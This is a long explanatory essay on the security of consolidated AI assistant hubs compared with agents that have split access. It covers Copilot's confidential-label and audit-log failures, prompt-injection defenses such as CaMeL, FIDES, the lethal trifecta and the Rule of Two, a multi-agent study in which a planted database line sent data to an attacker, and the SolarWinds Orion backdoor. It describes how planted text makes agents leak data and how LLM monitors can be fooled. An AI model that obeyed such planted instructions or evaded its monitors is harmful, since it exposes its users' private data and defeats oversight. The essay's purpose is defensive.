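Companies can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat drew on labeled emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers reported the problem on January 21. Microsoft's advisory of February 3 attributed it to a "code issue", and the fix was still rolling out on February 10.

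Microsoft told ITPro that the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see. That is a good point, because the user had written the emails and the permission check held. But the policy was meant to keep certain text away from the AI, no matter who was asking. Once a confidential draft is in the model's context, planted text in another message might get the model to send the draft somewhere. The incident suggests that limits enforced by the source system are more reliable than limits enforced by the hub's own code. It also shows that under central control, one error can remove a safeguard at many companies at once, and each of them has to wait for the vendor to restore it.

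Logging, one of the main benefits expected from consolidation, has failed too. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without recording that it had opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this just by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read the company's files through Copilot without the access appearing in the audit log. Another researcher had reported the flaw a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025, classed it as "important" and told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers.

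A different gap was open twelve days after the date Microsoft had set for that fix. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log some administrative actions from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025. The missing entries covered changes to who could use an agent, how users signed in and whether logging was on, the changes an investigator would most want to see.

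Consolidation is still better than personal chatbot accounts, which give the company no log at all. But a user who opened the file directly would normally have left a record, so for a time the hub gave insiders a way to read it that was harder to detect than the access they already had. A company that believes its log is complete may also wrongly conclude from an empty log that no one read the file.

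### The case from usefulness

Many people want hubs for reasons unrelated to security. Evans (2025), in *I'm the founder of a $4 billion software unicorn*, argues that AI is worthwhile only with "100% access to chats, meetings, projects, and files", and that companies should cut back on fragmented apps. Evans runs ClickUp, which sells a combined workspace with AI built in. He blames scattered data for the failure of most company AI projects but gives no evidence for this. Evans still advises against depending on a single vendor, because a change in its policy could upset a company's plans.

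*What fully automated firms will look like*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025, presents a more ambitious version of the case. It describes hypothetical companies in which AIs do all the work. A human chief executive sees only filtered reports and dashboards, so their picture of the company is always incomplete. A central AI could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, and send out copies of itself to act on what it had learned. Splitting such a system into compartments would remove much of its value.

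Patel gives the picture only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right, and it concerns AIs that can do almost anything a person can, which today's assistants cannot. Parts of the essay also support an objection. Patel expects that once labor is cheap to copy, a firm's essence will be its intellectual property. If so, stealing the central AI, which would hold that property, would come close to stealing the firm. Patel also expects a wider gap between the AI managers, who know everything, and the shareholders, who know roughly nothing. Outsiders would then struggle to notice if someone had taken control of the central AI.

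Employees who find the official assistant too restricted will go back to their own tools, leaving the company with the hub's risk on top of the scattered access the hub was meant to replace. The hub therefore has to be useful enough that people give up the alternatives, which puts pressure on the company to widen the hub's access.

### Using AI as the guard

Companies often give people too much access because narrow permissions are tedious to set up. SELinux, a set of tools for very detailed permissions on Linux computers, goes almost unused outside the military for this reason, according to *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. Redwood thinks AI could write and debug such permissions quickly. AI could also review every employee action and investigate anything odd, whereas human reviewers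 could check only a few actions.

Redwood's proposal most relevant to hubs is what it calls trust displacement. Today a system administrator needs powerful access to do the job and could misuse it. If an AI does the job on request, the company can take that access away from the administrator. A hub run this way would reduce the number of people whose stolen password could ruin the company, and the case for consolidation depends on this kind of reduction.

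*AgentBouncer* (2026) applies part of this idea to coding agents. It intercepts each operation before the computer carries it out. Fixed rules settle the routine cases, and a language model decides the rest based on whether the operation is safe and necessary for the task. An agent can finish a legitimate job even if the guard blocks one harmful step. However, this makes a language model part of the checkpoint, and *Ring-0 by Default* points out that a model used as a monitor still reads text that the agent controls.

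Redwood replies that the guard doesn't have to see text that an attacker could have written, and that a spy inside a company gets few chances to practice, since one failed attempt may get them caught. The second point is weaker for a hub that thousands of companies buy, because an attacker can get a copy and practice on it in private. Redwood also sets aside the possibility that the AI itself works against the company, and is "very unsure" how much these methods would reduce risk overall.

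IBM's study found that breaches cost organizations making extensive use of AI and automation in security an average of $4 million, compared with $5.93 million for those using none. Emerging Europe cautions that companies with mature security programs may buy these tools but also contain breaches faster for other reasons.

Apart from Patel and Redwood, most of those arguing for consolidation sell products that depend on it. Microsoft, Slack, OpenAI and ClickUp sell hubs or parts of them. Their critics have commercial ties too. Pistachio sells security training and monitoring, and Knowles's research appeared on the site of Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

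### What the position has to show

A guarded hub is safer only if central control lowers the chance of a breach elsewhere by more than the hub adds. On the invented figures used earlier, a hub limited to each employee's permissions must cut the risk to the other six systems by about 13 percent, and a hub that exposes everything must cut it by about 53 percent. Suppose, generously, that unofficial tools cause 43 percent of the risk to those systems, which is IBM's figure for the share of incidents that involved such tools. The limited hub would then offset its own risk if it eliminated about a third of the risk from unofficial tools. The hub that exposes everything could not offset its own risk even if it eliminated all of it, so it would also need to make the systems safer in some other way, such as by taking powerful access away from administrators.

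The savings also depend on what the company does after it buys the hub. The notes app, for example, can still read the marketing team's mail until somebody cancels its tokens. IBM's study can't show how often companies cancel old tokens or how much that helps, because it includes only organizations that had a breach. A better study would compare companies before and after they adopted a hub, counting the outside tools that held tokens, the tokens they canceled and the break-ins that followed.

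## The case for splitting access among separate agents

The case for a guarded hub depends on the guard working. People who would split access assume that an attacker can take over any agent sooner or later, and they arrange access so that taking over one gives the attacker little. At the example company, they would replace the assistant that reads all six systems with several agents, each closed off from the others' data.

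In October, Satya Nadella (2026), chief executive of Microsoft, which sells a hub, also argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat any AI model as compromised from the start. Nobody can trace a model's answer to particular training data the way engineers could trace older software's behavior to a specific piece of code, yet companies still give models their most sensitive data and let them act on it. Nadella would manage models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control without being malicious. He would have companies establish each model's identity, limit what it can do, log its activity, set boundaries around it and let an authorized person stop it in the middle of a task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that, in Nadella's view,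 a model provider's assurances do not relieve the customer of responsibility.

Nadella's essay supports the assumption behind splitting access more than it supports splitting itself. He wants the controls on a model to sit outside it, much as Anderson did in 1972, and he warns that models watching other models can become "nested black boxes". A single hub behind a strict gateway would meet most of the requirements he lists. He came closer to arguing for splitting in Sydney in November, when he said that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026).

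### What splitting does to the expected loss

In the invented figures used earlier, the single hub was worth 8 to a thief, had a 2 percent yearly chance of a breach and added 0.16 to the company's expected loss. Suppose four agents replace it, holding mail and chat (worth 2), files and customer records (2), code (1) and personnel (1). If each has the same 2 percent chance of a takeover, the expected loss is:

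(2 + 2 + 1 + 1) × 0.02 = 0.12

The saving of 0.04 comes entirely from the extra value of combined records, which no single agent can now put together. Splitting mostly replaces a rare total loss with more frequent small ones. With four agents to defend, the chance that somebody takes over at least one of them in a year rises from 2 percent to about 7.8 percent. But if the agents fail independently, the chance of losing everything drops from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 6 million.

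Agents seldom fail independently, though. Four agents built on the same model will probably be fooled by the same planted text, which is Geer's monoculture problem and a reason to follow Nadella's advice to use more than one model. The orchestrator is a bigger worry because it can call on all four. If an attacker took it over in one year out of 200 and got everything, that would add 8 × 0.005 = 0.04 to the expected loss, bringing it back to 0.16. The chance of total loss would still be a quarter of the single hub's. Much of the design work on split systems therefore goes into keeping text from outsiders away from the component that directs the others.

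### Need-to-know and the Chinese Wall

Armies and intelligence agencies have long split access. In the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard formal account of military secrecy, each document has a classification and a set of categories, and each person has a clearance and a list of need-to-know categories. People may read a document only if their clearance is high enough and their list covers all of its categories. An officer cleared for secrets about submarines can't read a secret file about tanks. The example company's four agents follow the same idea. The code agent's list contains only code, no matter how senior the person asking is.

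A fixed list can't express a rule that depends on what somebody has already read. In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, gave a mathematical form to a rule of that kind from the financial world. An analyst at a finance house may advise an oil company or its rival, but not both. Brewer and Nash group all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a *conflict-of-interest class*. A person may read a file only if one of these conditions is true:

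- The file is in the same company's dataset as a file the person has already read.
- The file is in a conflict-of-interest class from which the person has read nothing.

A new analyst can open any company's files. Once she opens Oil Company A's, the system will block her from Oil Company B's, and vice versa, but she can still open Bank A's because banks and oil companies are in different classes. The computer has to record who has read what, which Bell-LaPadula does not require. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. A list of permissions doesn't show whether the stand-in has already read a rival's file.

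The reading rule still lets an analyst read about Oil Company A and copy what she learns into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B can see it. Brewer and Nash's writing rule prevents this by letting a person write to a dataset only if the reading rule allows access to it and the person cannot read any undisguised information in another company's dataset. An analyst with access to two clients' files can therefore write to neither. Information disguised so that nobody can identify the company may move freely. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) point out that the original writing rule can be interpreted in several ways, and that people can lose permission to write that they had before. They restated the model and had a computer check the proofs.

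The rule fits AI agents well because leaks often result from a sequence of actions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes a test in which a user asks an agent to read a document meant for partners and then a confidential quarterly report, and to send an outside partner a summary of both. Each reading is harmless, and the documents' text does not show that combining them violates policy. A check on what the session has read would detect the violation. Under the writing rule, an agent that had opened the quarterly report could no longer write to the partner.

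The same approach could keep secret the fact that the example company is for sale. An administrator could put the finance director's mail, the personnel records and the customer records in one conflict class, so that no session could read more than one of them. But somebody would have to foresee that this combination was dangerous, and legitimate questions that need two of the three would fail.

Brewer and Nash also calculated how many people the policy needs. If a class contains five car makers, a firm must employ at least five analysts to cover them all. Agents remove most of that expense because a company can start a new session for each question, and a new session retains nothing from earlier ones unless the product has a memory feature. But Brewer and Nash insisted that the rule apply to the person rather than to each program, because otherwise one person could open both rivals' files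 by using two programs. Splitting a hub leaves the same loophole if the orchestrator collects all four agents' answers, so the rule has to apply to the orchestrator too.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An analyst who carries a secret across the wall at least has to want to. An AI agent may do it because a document told it to. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the three things that together let a stranger steal data this way:

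- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Data can leave by many routes. Besides sending an email, an agent can leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click, because the web address can contain the stolen text. Vendors have usually responded to such attacks by closing the route that the attacker used. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security, and advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions at once.

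Splitting a hub by department often leaves a single agent with private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* reviews common connectors individually. A mail connector supplies all three by itself, because it holds contracts and passwords, receives messages from anybody and can send replies. A customer database holds personal details, and strangers can fill in the web forms that feed it. Connectors can also supply all three in combination. If an assistant can read internal articles and answer support tickets, a customer can file a ticket that makes it post an internal article as the reply. Even a connector that vendors describe as "read-only" may let data out, because a search sends its query to whoever runs the service. PromptArmor sells assessments of such risks, but readers can check its list against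 the connectors' own documentation.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires an agent to read untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally, the agent should not work alone. A person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta gives the example of an agent that manages someone's inbox and receives a spam message telling it to forward private mail. Any one of three limits would guard against this. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, so it never sees the spam. It could have no access to private mail, so it has none to forward.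 Or it could be allowed to write only to trusted recipients, unless a person checks each draft before it goes out.

The two ideas differ mainly in the third ingredient. Willison is concerned with theft, so an agent that can delete the company's files but can't send them anywhere does not have his trifecta. Meta's rule counts deleting as changing something, so an agent that reads strangers' email and can delete sensitive files has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta's rule is looser in another respect, because it counts properties within a session and allows an agent to change which ones it has partway through. An agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate for good before gaining access to internal systems. As with the Chinese Wall, the agent's earlier actions limit what it may do next. However, any text planted during the browsing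 is still in the model's context and can distort the answer.

Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) to Meta marking the pairing of A and C as safe. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. At the example company, that might be an agent that reads comments on the public website and can edit its pages. The objection is right, but accounting for it makes the rule less simple. Meta treats the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and warns that a user may confirm a dangerous action without thinking.

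### Separate accounts and short-lived tokens

The simplest split gives each department an agent with its own account. The logs then show which agent opened a file, and an administrator can suspend the personnel agent without stopping the others. Each account limits what its agent can do, whatever the model tries to do. OpenAI likewise asks companies that use its agents to have permission controls that remain effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

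A department account can repeat the shared account's fault on a smaller scale if, for instance, the personnel agent answers anyone who asks. The company avoids this by limiting each agent to what both it and the person asking have permission to open. When the sales representative asks, the mail-and-chat agent can open the representative's own mail and the sales team's chat, and the personnel agent can open nothing. An attacker who takes over the mail-and-chat agent can't use it to reach the customer records, even though the representative could open them.

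The company can also limit how long access lasts. When the representative asks about one customer, a separate issuing service could create a token that reads only that customer's record and expires in ten minutes. Suppose 300 employees have each connected four systems to a hub that stores long-lived tokens. An intruder who breaks into the store finds 1,200 tokens. If tokens instead last ten minutes, and twenty questions that each need three systems are in progress, the intruder finds about sixty, most of which allow very little.

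The service that issues access tokens can create any token, which makes it the most valuable target for an attacker. But it is a small program that never reads email, so it is much easier to test and guard than a single agent with access across the organization. Short-lived tokens help little against instructions planted in text that an agent reads, because the agent can follow them while its token is still valid. The issuing service also has to decide what a token allows from the employee's request alone, before any model has read outside text. Otherwise, planted instructions could lead a model to request a broader token.

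### A reader without tools

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing agents by their exposure to untrusted text instead of by department. In his *dual LLM* design, one language model plans and acts but never sees text from outsiders, while another reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose the sales representative asks for a summary of a customer's latest email to be posted in the sales team's chat. The planning model calls for three steps. A program fetches the email and stores it under a label, such as "email 1". The reading model summarizes email 1, and the program stores the result as "summary 1". The program then posts summary 1 to the chat. The planning model handles only the labels, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. The reading model may well follow the instruction, but it can't send or open anything.

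The attacker can still corrupt what the reading model produces. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells the reading model to write an empty summary. A false value can do more damage than an empty one if the next step depends on it, as when the planner sends a file to an address that the reading model was asked to find.

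### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to deal with false values (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for it in a restricted form of the programming language Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the program passes the text to a reading model that has no tools.

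Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The program reads the channel, has the reading model extract Bob's address, and sends the message. An attacker who can post in the channel writes that Bob has a new address and gives their own. The post doesn't change the program's steps, because the planning model finished the program before the agent read the channel. But it does change the address the reading model extracts, so a plain dual LLM design would send the message to the attacker.

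CaMeL records where each value in the program came from and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks this record against a short rule, written in advance, that allows or refuses the action. The rule for sending messages could refuse any address that came from a source outsiders can write to. The interpreter can also ask the user to confirm an action, as TechSpot explains. A program may contain alternatives, such as one step if a meeting is on Friday and another if it isn't. Untrusted text can influence which alternative runs but can't add a new one. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years and that the CaMeL paper was finally an exception.

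Because the interpreter checks one action at a time, it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate an incident ticket before finishing. It can refuse to disconnect a machine from the network without the incident team's approval, but only when the program reaches that step, which may come after a long and wasted analysis. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the finished program before any of it runs. Their software checks every path the program could take for one that breaks a rule. It sends any such path back to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. Because the software assumes that loops might run any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

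### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also tracks where data has been, but its planning model can work step by step and look at results as they arrive, instead of writing the whole program in advance. Each piece of data carries an *integrity* label, which records whether it is trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label, which lists who may read it.

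The system combines labels when it combines data. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted. Only people who may read every source may read the result:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose that at the example company, the representative, the sales director and the finance director may read a contract, and the representative, the sales director and the support manager may read a chat. Only the representative and the sales director may read an answer that draws on both.

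Two rules use these labels. An agent may take an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced that choice. It may send data through a channel only if everyone who can see the channel is allowed to read the data. The second rule, which protects confidentiality, would not by itself stop planted text from steering the agent, but it would limit where the data could go.

Under the rule about trusted actions, reading a single email from an outsider would leave the planning model unable to do much for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by hiding any result that would change the session's label if the planner saw it. The planner can pass the hidden result to a tool, or have a reading model answer a question about it in a fixed form, such as yes or no for whether an email contains a meeting request. That answer is still untrusted, but it can carry only one bit of information,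 and a company may decide that one bit can't contain a dangerous instruction.

Labels do not solve the aggregation problem. Somebody allowed to read the mail, the personnel records and the customer records is also allowed to read any answer that combines them, even one that reveals that the company is for sale. Preventing this takes a rule like Brewer and Nash's. Costa and colleagues also accept that, in their design, somebody who can watch the order in which an agent uses its tools may infer a little about the private data behind its decisions.

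### Passing work between agents

These protections can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. An orchestrator directed one agent that could search a database and another that could send email and Slack messages. They planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address, then asked the system to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack.

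The database agent and the orchestrator treated the planted line as data, and their programs did not change. The orchestrator then put the summary in a request to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's instructions. The messaging agent therefore read the planted line as part of the request and sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker. The researchers had set no rules about who could receive data. But a rule that trusted any address the user supplied might not have helped, because the messaging agent took the attacker's address to be part of its user's instructions.

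Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this with two separate channels between agents. One carries instructions, and only a planning model that has seen no untrusted text can write to it. The other carries data with a record of its origin, and the receiving agent's planner can't read the data. A company that splits its hub into department agents connected by ordinary chat messages has neither of these channels.

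### One planted email, three designs

In the earlier example, the sales representative's planted email contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to send the customer list to an outside address. The representative asks what has happened with that customer since the last call. The example assumes that any model that reads the instruction follows it, and that each design acts with the representative's permissions, which include sending mail.

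| Step | Single hub | One agent per department | Departments, plus a reader without tools and labels on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line reaches a model | The model that also has the files and customer records | The mail-and-chat agent | A reader that can't use any tool |
| The model tries to get the customer list | Succeeds, because the representative may open it | Fails, because this agent can't open customer records | Fails, because the reader can't request anything |
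| The model tries to write to the outside address | Sends the list | Sends the representative's mail and the team's chat instead | Fails, because the plan for this question has no sending step |
| The result goes to the orchestrator | No handoff | The line may travel along and become an order to the records agent | The result travels as data, which the planner can't read |
| The representative reads the answer | It may be false | It may be false | It may be false |

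The single hub stops nothing. It keeps the code and personnel records safe only because the representative can't open them either.

The department split protects the customer list, at least at first, but the mail-and-chat agent has all three of Willison's ingredients. The chat contains the lowest price the sales director would accept, which may be worth more to a competitor than the list. The company could fix this by having a separate agent, which never reads incoming messages, send all mail. The planted line could then do harm only if the orchestrator repeated it. For example, the mail agent's summary might end with a claim that the task also requires the full customer list. An orchestrator that reads the summary as ordinary text might ask the records agent for the list and tell the sending agent where to send it.

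In the third design, the attacker can still manipulate the answer. If one reader summarizes the email and the customer record together, the planted line can instruct it to put details from the record into a link. If the representative clicks the link, those details go to the attacker's website. The rules that Costa and colleagues describe normally treat a reply to the user as harmless, although a company can choose to check replies too. Using a separate reader for each source prevents the leak, since the reader that sees the email never sees the record. But the representative then gets two summaries instead of one answer that connects them, which was much of the reason for having a hub.

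The attacker can also lie, which requires no access to anything. The representative may act on a false summary such as "the customer has accepted the new price."

Now suppose the representative asks the assistant to email the customer a summary of open issues. If the system takes the address from the customer record, which only the company's staff can edit, a planted line about a "new address" has no effect. If the representative asks to use the address in the last email, the system has to refuse or ask for confirmation. The summary draws on the sales team's chat, which the customer may not read, so the confidentiality rule blocks the message. This keeps the lowest price secret, but it also blocks a summary that contains nothing secret, because labels record only the sources used to write a text. Somebody then has to read the draft and approve it. If that person approves it without reading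 closely, the planted line may put a false promise into a message that the company sends under its own name.

Open-ended requests, such as "deal with whatever this customer asks for", are the hardest to handle because no planner can write the program for them without knowing what the email contains. Costa and colleagues let the agent that reads the email choose from a fixed list of actions, perhaps "schedule a meeting", "send the public price list" and "forward to support". An attacker can then make that agent pick the wrong item but can't add one. The list is safe only if the company would do every item on it for a stranger.

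## What attacks on monitoring software show about hubs

Long before AI assistants, companies gave one program access to most of their computers in order to monitor them. Attackers have since taken over several of these monitoring tools, and investigators have had years to work out the consequences. The best-documented case is the attack on Orion, a tool made by the Texas company SolarWinds.

### Why Orion had so much access

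Orion shows administrators which servers, applications and network devices are working, and lets them manage the devices' settings from one place. To do this, it has to log in to many kinds of machines. According to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" so that it could monitor everything it had to. Anyone who took over the Orion server could use its powerful accounts on any machine that trusted them.

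At the example company, Orion would log in to the mail server only to check that it was running, but the account it used might have permission to open every mailbox.

SolarWinds told US regulators in December 2020 that roughly 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers had Orion, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. They included many federal agencies and Fortune 500 companies.

### How a tampered update reached the customers

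Hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that date from the company's chief executive in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). An earlier GAO account put the start in September 2019. Five months after the breach was discovered, SolarWinds still didn't know how the hackers had got in. It thought the most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing or a phishing message. The hackers used stolen logins to study its development systems and read some employees' email for at least nine months.

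In October 2019 the attackers inserted harmless code into Orion to test whether it would reach the finished product, and it did. In early 2020 they did the same with a *backdoor*, hidden code that lets an intruder control a computer from outside. They planted a tool on the machines that turn source code into a finished program, and the tool added the backdoor at that step, so a programmer who reviewed Orion's source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the result with its genuine certificate, which customers' computers check to confirm that an update is authentic. Customers who installed updates promptly, as security specialists advise, also installed the backdoor.

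*Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), by the security firm FireEye, describes how the backdoor worked. The backdoor did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days. It then checked the computer for antivirus and forensic programs, and waited if it found certain ones. Otherwise it looked up an internet domain name that contained the name of the victim's network in coded form. The attackers controlled the server that answered these lookups, so they could decode the name and identify the victim. The server's answer could shut the backdoor down permanently or direct it to a second server for commands. The backdoor's messages imitated Orion's ordinary traffic to SolarWinds.

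### From the Orion server to the mail

FireEye was itself a victim. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate Intelligence Committee about the break-in at its *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The attackers first took keys and tokens so that they could log in as FireEye's employees did. Next they targeted particular people's mail and documents in Microsoft 365. Then they took what was specific to the victim, which in FireEye's case was the tools it uses to test its clients' defenses.

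The attackers got from Orion to the mail through the sign-in system. Many organizations run a server that confirms employees' identities to outside services. When someone opens their cloud mail, this server issues a short statement of who they are, signed with a secret certificate, and the mail service accepts any statement with that signature. The attackers used their access through Orion to steal the certificate, which let them write valid statements for anyone in the organization without a password or a second proof of identity. CISA also found that they had added their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read data in Microsoft's cloud. The attackers targeted the mailboxes of IT staff and of the people who respond to break-ins, which would have shown them whether anyone had noticed the attack.

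FireEye noticed something odd on its network in November 2020 and put almost 100 people on the investigation. The earliest trace of the intruders led to an Orion server. With no other leads, the investigators converted the update's 18,000 files into more than a million lines of low-level machine instructions and found the backdoor in them. Mandia told the senators that this was the last place anyone would look. FireEye published its findings on December 13, and the same day CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect affected Orion devices. By December 15, a group of companies had taken over the lookup address and made it return an answer that shut the backdoor down. This did not help victims whose intruders had already moved on to other servers.

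### Eighteen thousand exposed, about a hundred exploited

Press reports often gave the number of victims as 18,000. The published figures count different things:

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Customers with Orion | About 33,000 |
| Customers that downloaded a tampered version | Nearly 18,000 |
| Computer systems the SVR could have spied on or disrupted, according to the White House | More than 16,000 |
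| Customers hacked through the backdoor, by SolarWinds' estimate | Fewer than 100 |
| Organizations Microsoft saw under attack in its cloud | About 60 |

The 18,000 customers who downloaded the backdoor include some who never installed the update and some whose Orion server had no internet connection. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of the lookup records that the attackers exploited fewer than 100 of them. The company would prefer a low number, but Microsoft's count and the government's figure of about 100 organizations are close to it. The attackers therefore exploited roughly one in 180 of those customers.

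Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) concludes that the SolarWinds attackers considered their backdoor in Orion, the company's monitoring software, too valuable to lose. They used it only to install a second program, which a different Windows process started later, so that defenders who caught the second program would find no trail leading to Orion. They prepared different file names, servers and settings for each computer, which kept one victim's discoveries from helping another. Microsoft estimates that they spent about a month choosing victims and making these preparations. They removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, probably because they had enough interesting targets by then.

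The need for secrecy limits the number of victims. Suppose each victim has a 1 percent chance of noticing the intruders, and one discovery exposes the backdoor everywhere. The chance that nobody has noticed after *n* victims is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 percent for 100 victims and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. The 1 percent is invented, but any similar figure would push intruders toward choosing few victims. Cheap labor from AI agents doesn't remove the risk that comes with each extra victim, though agents may lower it if they make fewer mistakes.

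### Was Orion the prize or the way in?

The attackers wanted email and, according to CISA, further opportunities to tamper with software suppliers. Orion's own records, such as which machines were running, interested them mainly as a guide to the network. Orion gave them a way in, and they no longer needed it once they had working logins.

Like Orion, an AI hub gives attackers a way in, but it also has access to the mail and files that the SVR was after. At an Orion customer, the attackers had to get from the monitoring server to the sign-in system and from there to the mail. With a hub, they could have skipped those steps, so a hub is a better target than Orion was and gives defenders fewer chances to catch the intruder.

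The case also offers evidence that the central tool was not decisive. CISA found victims of the same campaign who did not use Orion or whose copy the attackers had not exploited. In some of these break-ins, the attackers guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator accounts. Mandia described the SVR's campaign as decades old and the Orion backdoor as only its 2020 method. Removing Orion from every agency would have hindered the attackers but not stopped them. They depended more on the sign-in system, which a company has whether or not it buys an AI hub.

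### What would have contained it

Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA whether firewalls that blocked Orion servers from connecting to the internet would have neutralized the malware. In a letter of June 3, 2021, CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have done so. The backdoor needed a response from outside to receive commands. CISA had seen victims with such firewalls, where the backdoor's attempts to connect failed and no further intrusion followed.

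Blocking traffic that a system doesn't need was inexpensive, and the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute already advised it. SolarWinds' chief executive told Wyden's office that Orion had no need to contact unknown servers and gained little from contacting SolarWinds' own. Yet CISA told Wyden it had no data on how many federal agencies had divided their internal networks to slow an intruder. CISA also considered it impractical to dictate firewall settings to agencies whose needs differed.

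CISA added that such blocking would not stop every kind of intrusion and might not suit every agency. Experts who spoke to SC Media objected that blocking outbound traffic alone would not have protected organizations from infiltration. They have a point about the campaign as a whole, since a firewall around Orion does not stop an attacker who guesses a password. But blocking Orion's outbound traffic would have closed this route with one rule per server.

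CISA's instructions for putting Orion back into service went further and amount to dividing it up. The instructions told organizations to:

- keep Orion in a closed part of the network and block its traffic to and from the internet
- let a copy of Orion running in a cloud service monitor only that cloud
- give copies on the organization's own premises no cloud accounts at all
- change every password Orion had used, and give its accounts as little privilege as possible
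- store its logs for at least 180 days in a separate system

With these rules, an intruder in the office copy of Orion would find no cloud account to steal. A tampered update would still get into the server, but the damage would stop sooner. SolarWinds also began building its software in three separate environments with separate logins and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way.

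### What the government's response revealed

Federal agencies had trouble finding out what the hackers had done. Some had kept logs for only 90 or 180 days, and others had kept none. Six agencies had too little information to determine what had happened on their networks, according to GAO's review, as excerpted in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). In June 2021, six months after the discovery, CISA was still helping several agencies remove the intruders, and GAO warned that hidden access might remain. Restrictions on sharing information slowed the agencies' work with one another and with companies. A later GAO review found that some agencies still did not meet federal logging requirements.

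The lookup records give a fair idea of how many organizations the attackers chose, but nobody can be sure what the attackers took from victims that had no logs.

D'Souza (2021), in *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, told Congress that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted seven basic practices for managing risk from suppliers. Only six had a process for reviewing suppliers before buying from them, and none had one for assessing supplier risk across the whole agency. A review before purchase would probably not have caught the backdoor, because SolarWinds was a real company whose source code was clean. A list of where Orion ran and what its accounts could access would have helped more, since agencies needed that information in December 2020. A company with an AI hub could list in advance where its connectors run and what they can access.

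### Centreon, Kaseya and Sisense

Centreon is French monitoring software that does much the same job as Orion. In February 2021 France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, described a campaign that had run from late 2017 to 2020 and mostly hit IT providers, especially web-hosting companies. The attackers got into individual Centreon servers that their owners had left reachable from the internet, rather than tampering with an update. ANSSI could not determine how they got in, but it linked their methods to Sandworm, a group of Russian military hackers. Centreon replied that the victims were running outdated free versions and that none was a paying customer. A central tool can therefore be compromised because its owner left it exposed, even if the supplier is honest and uncompromised. ANSSI advised keeping the web pages of such tools off the internet or putting a separate login in front of them.

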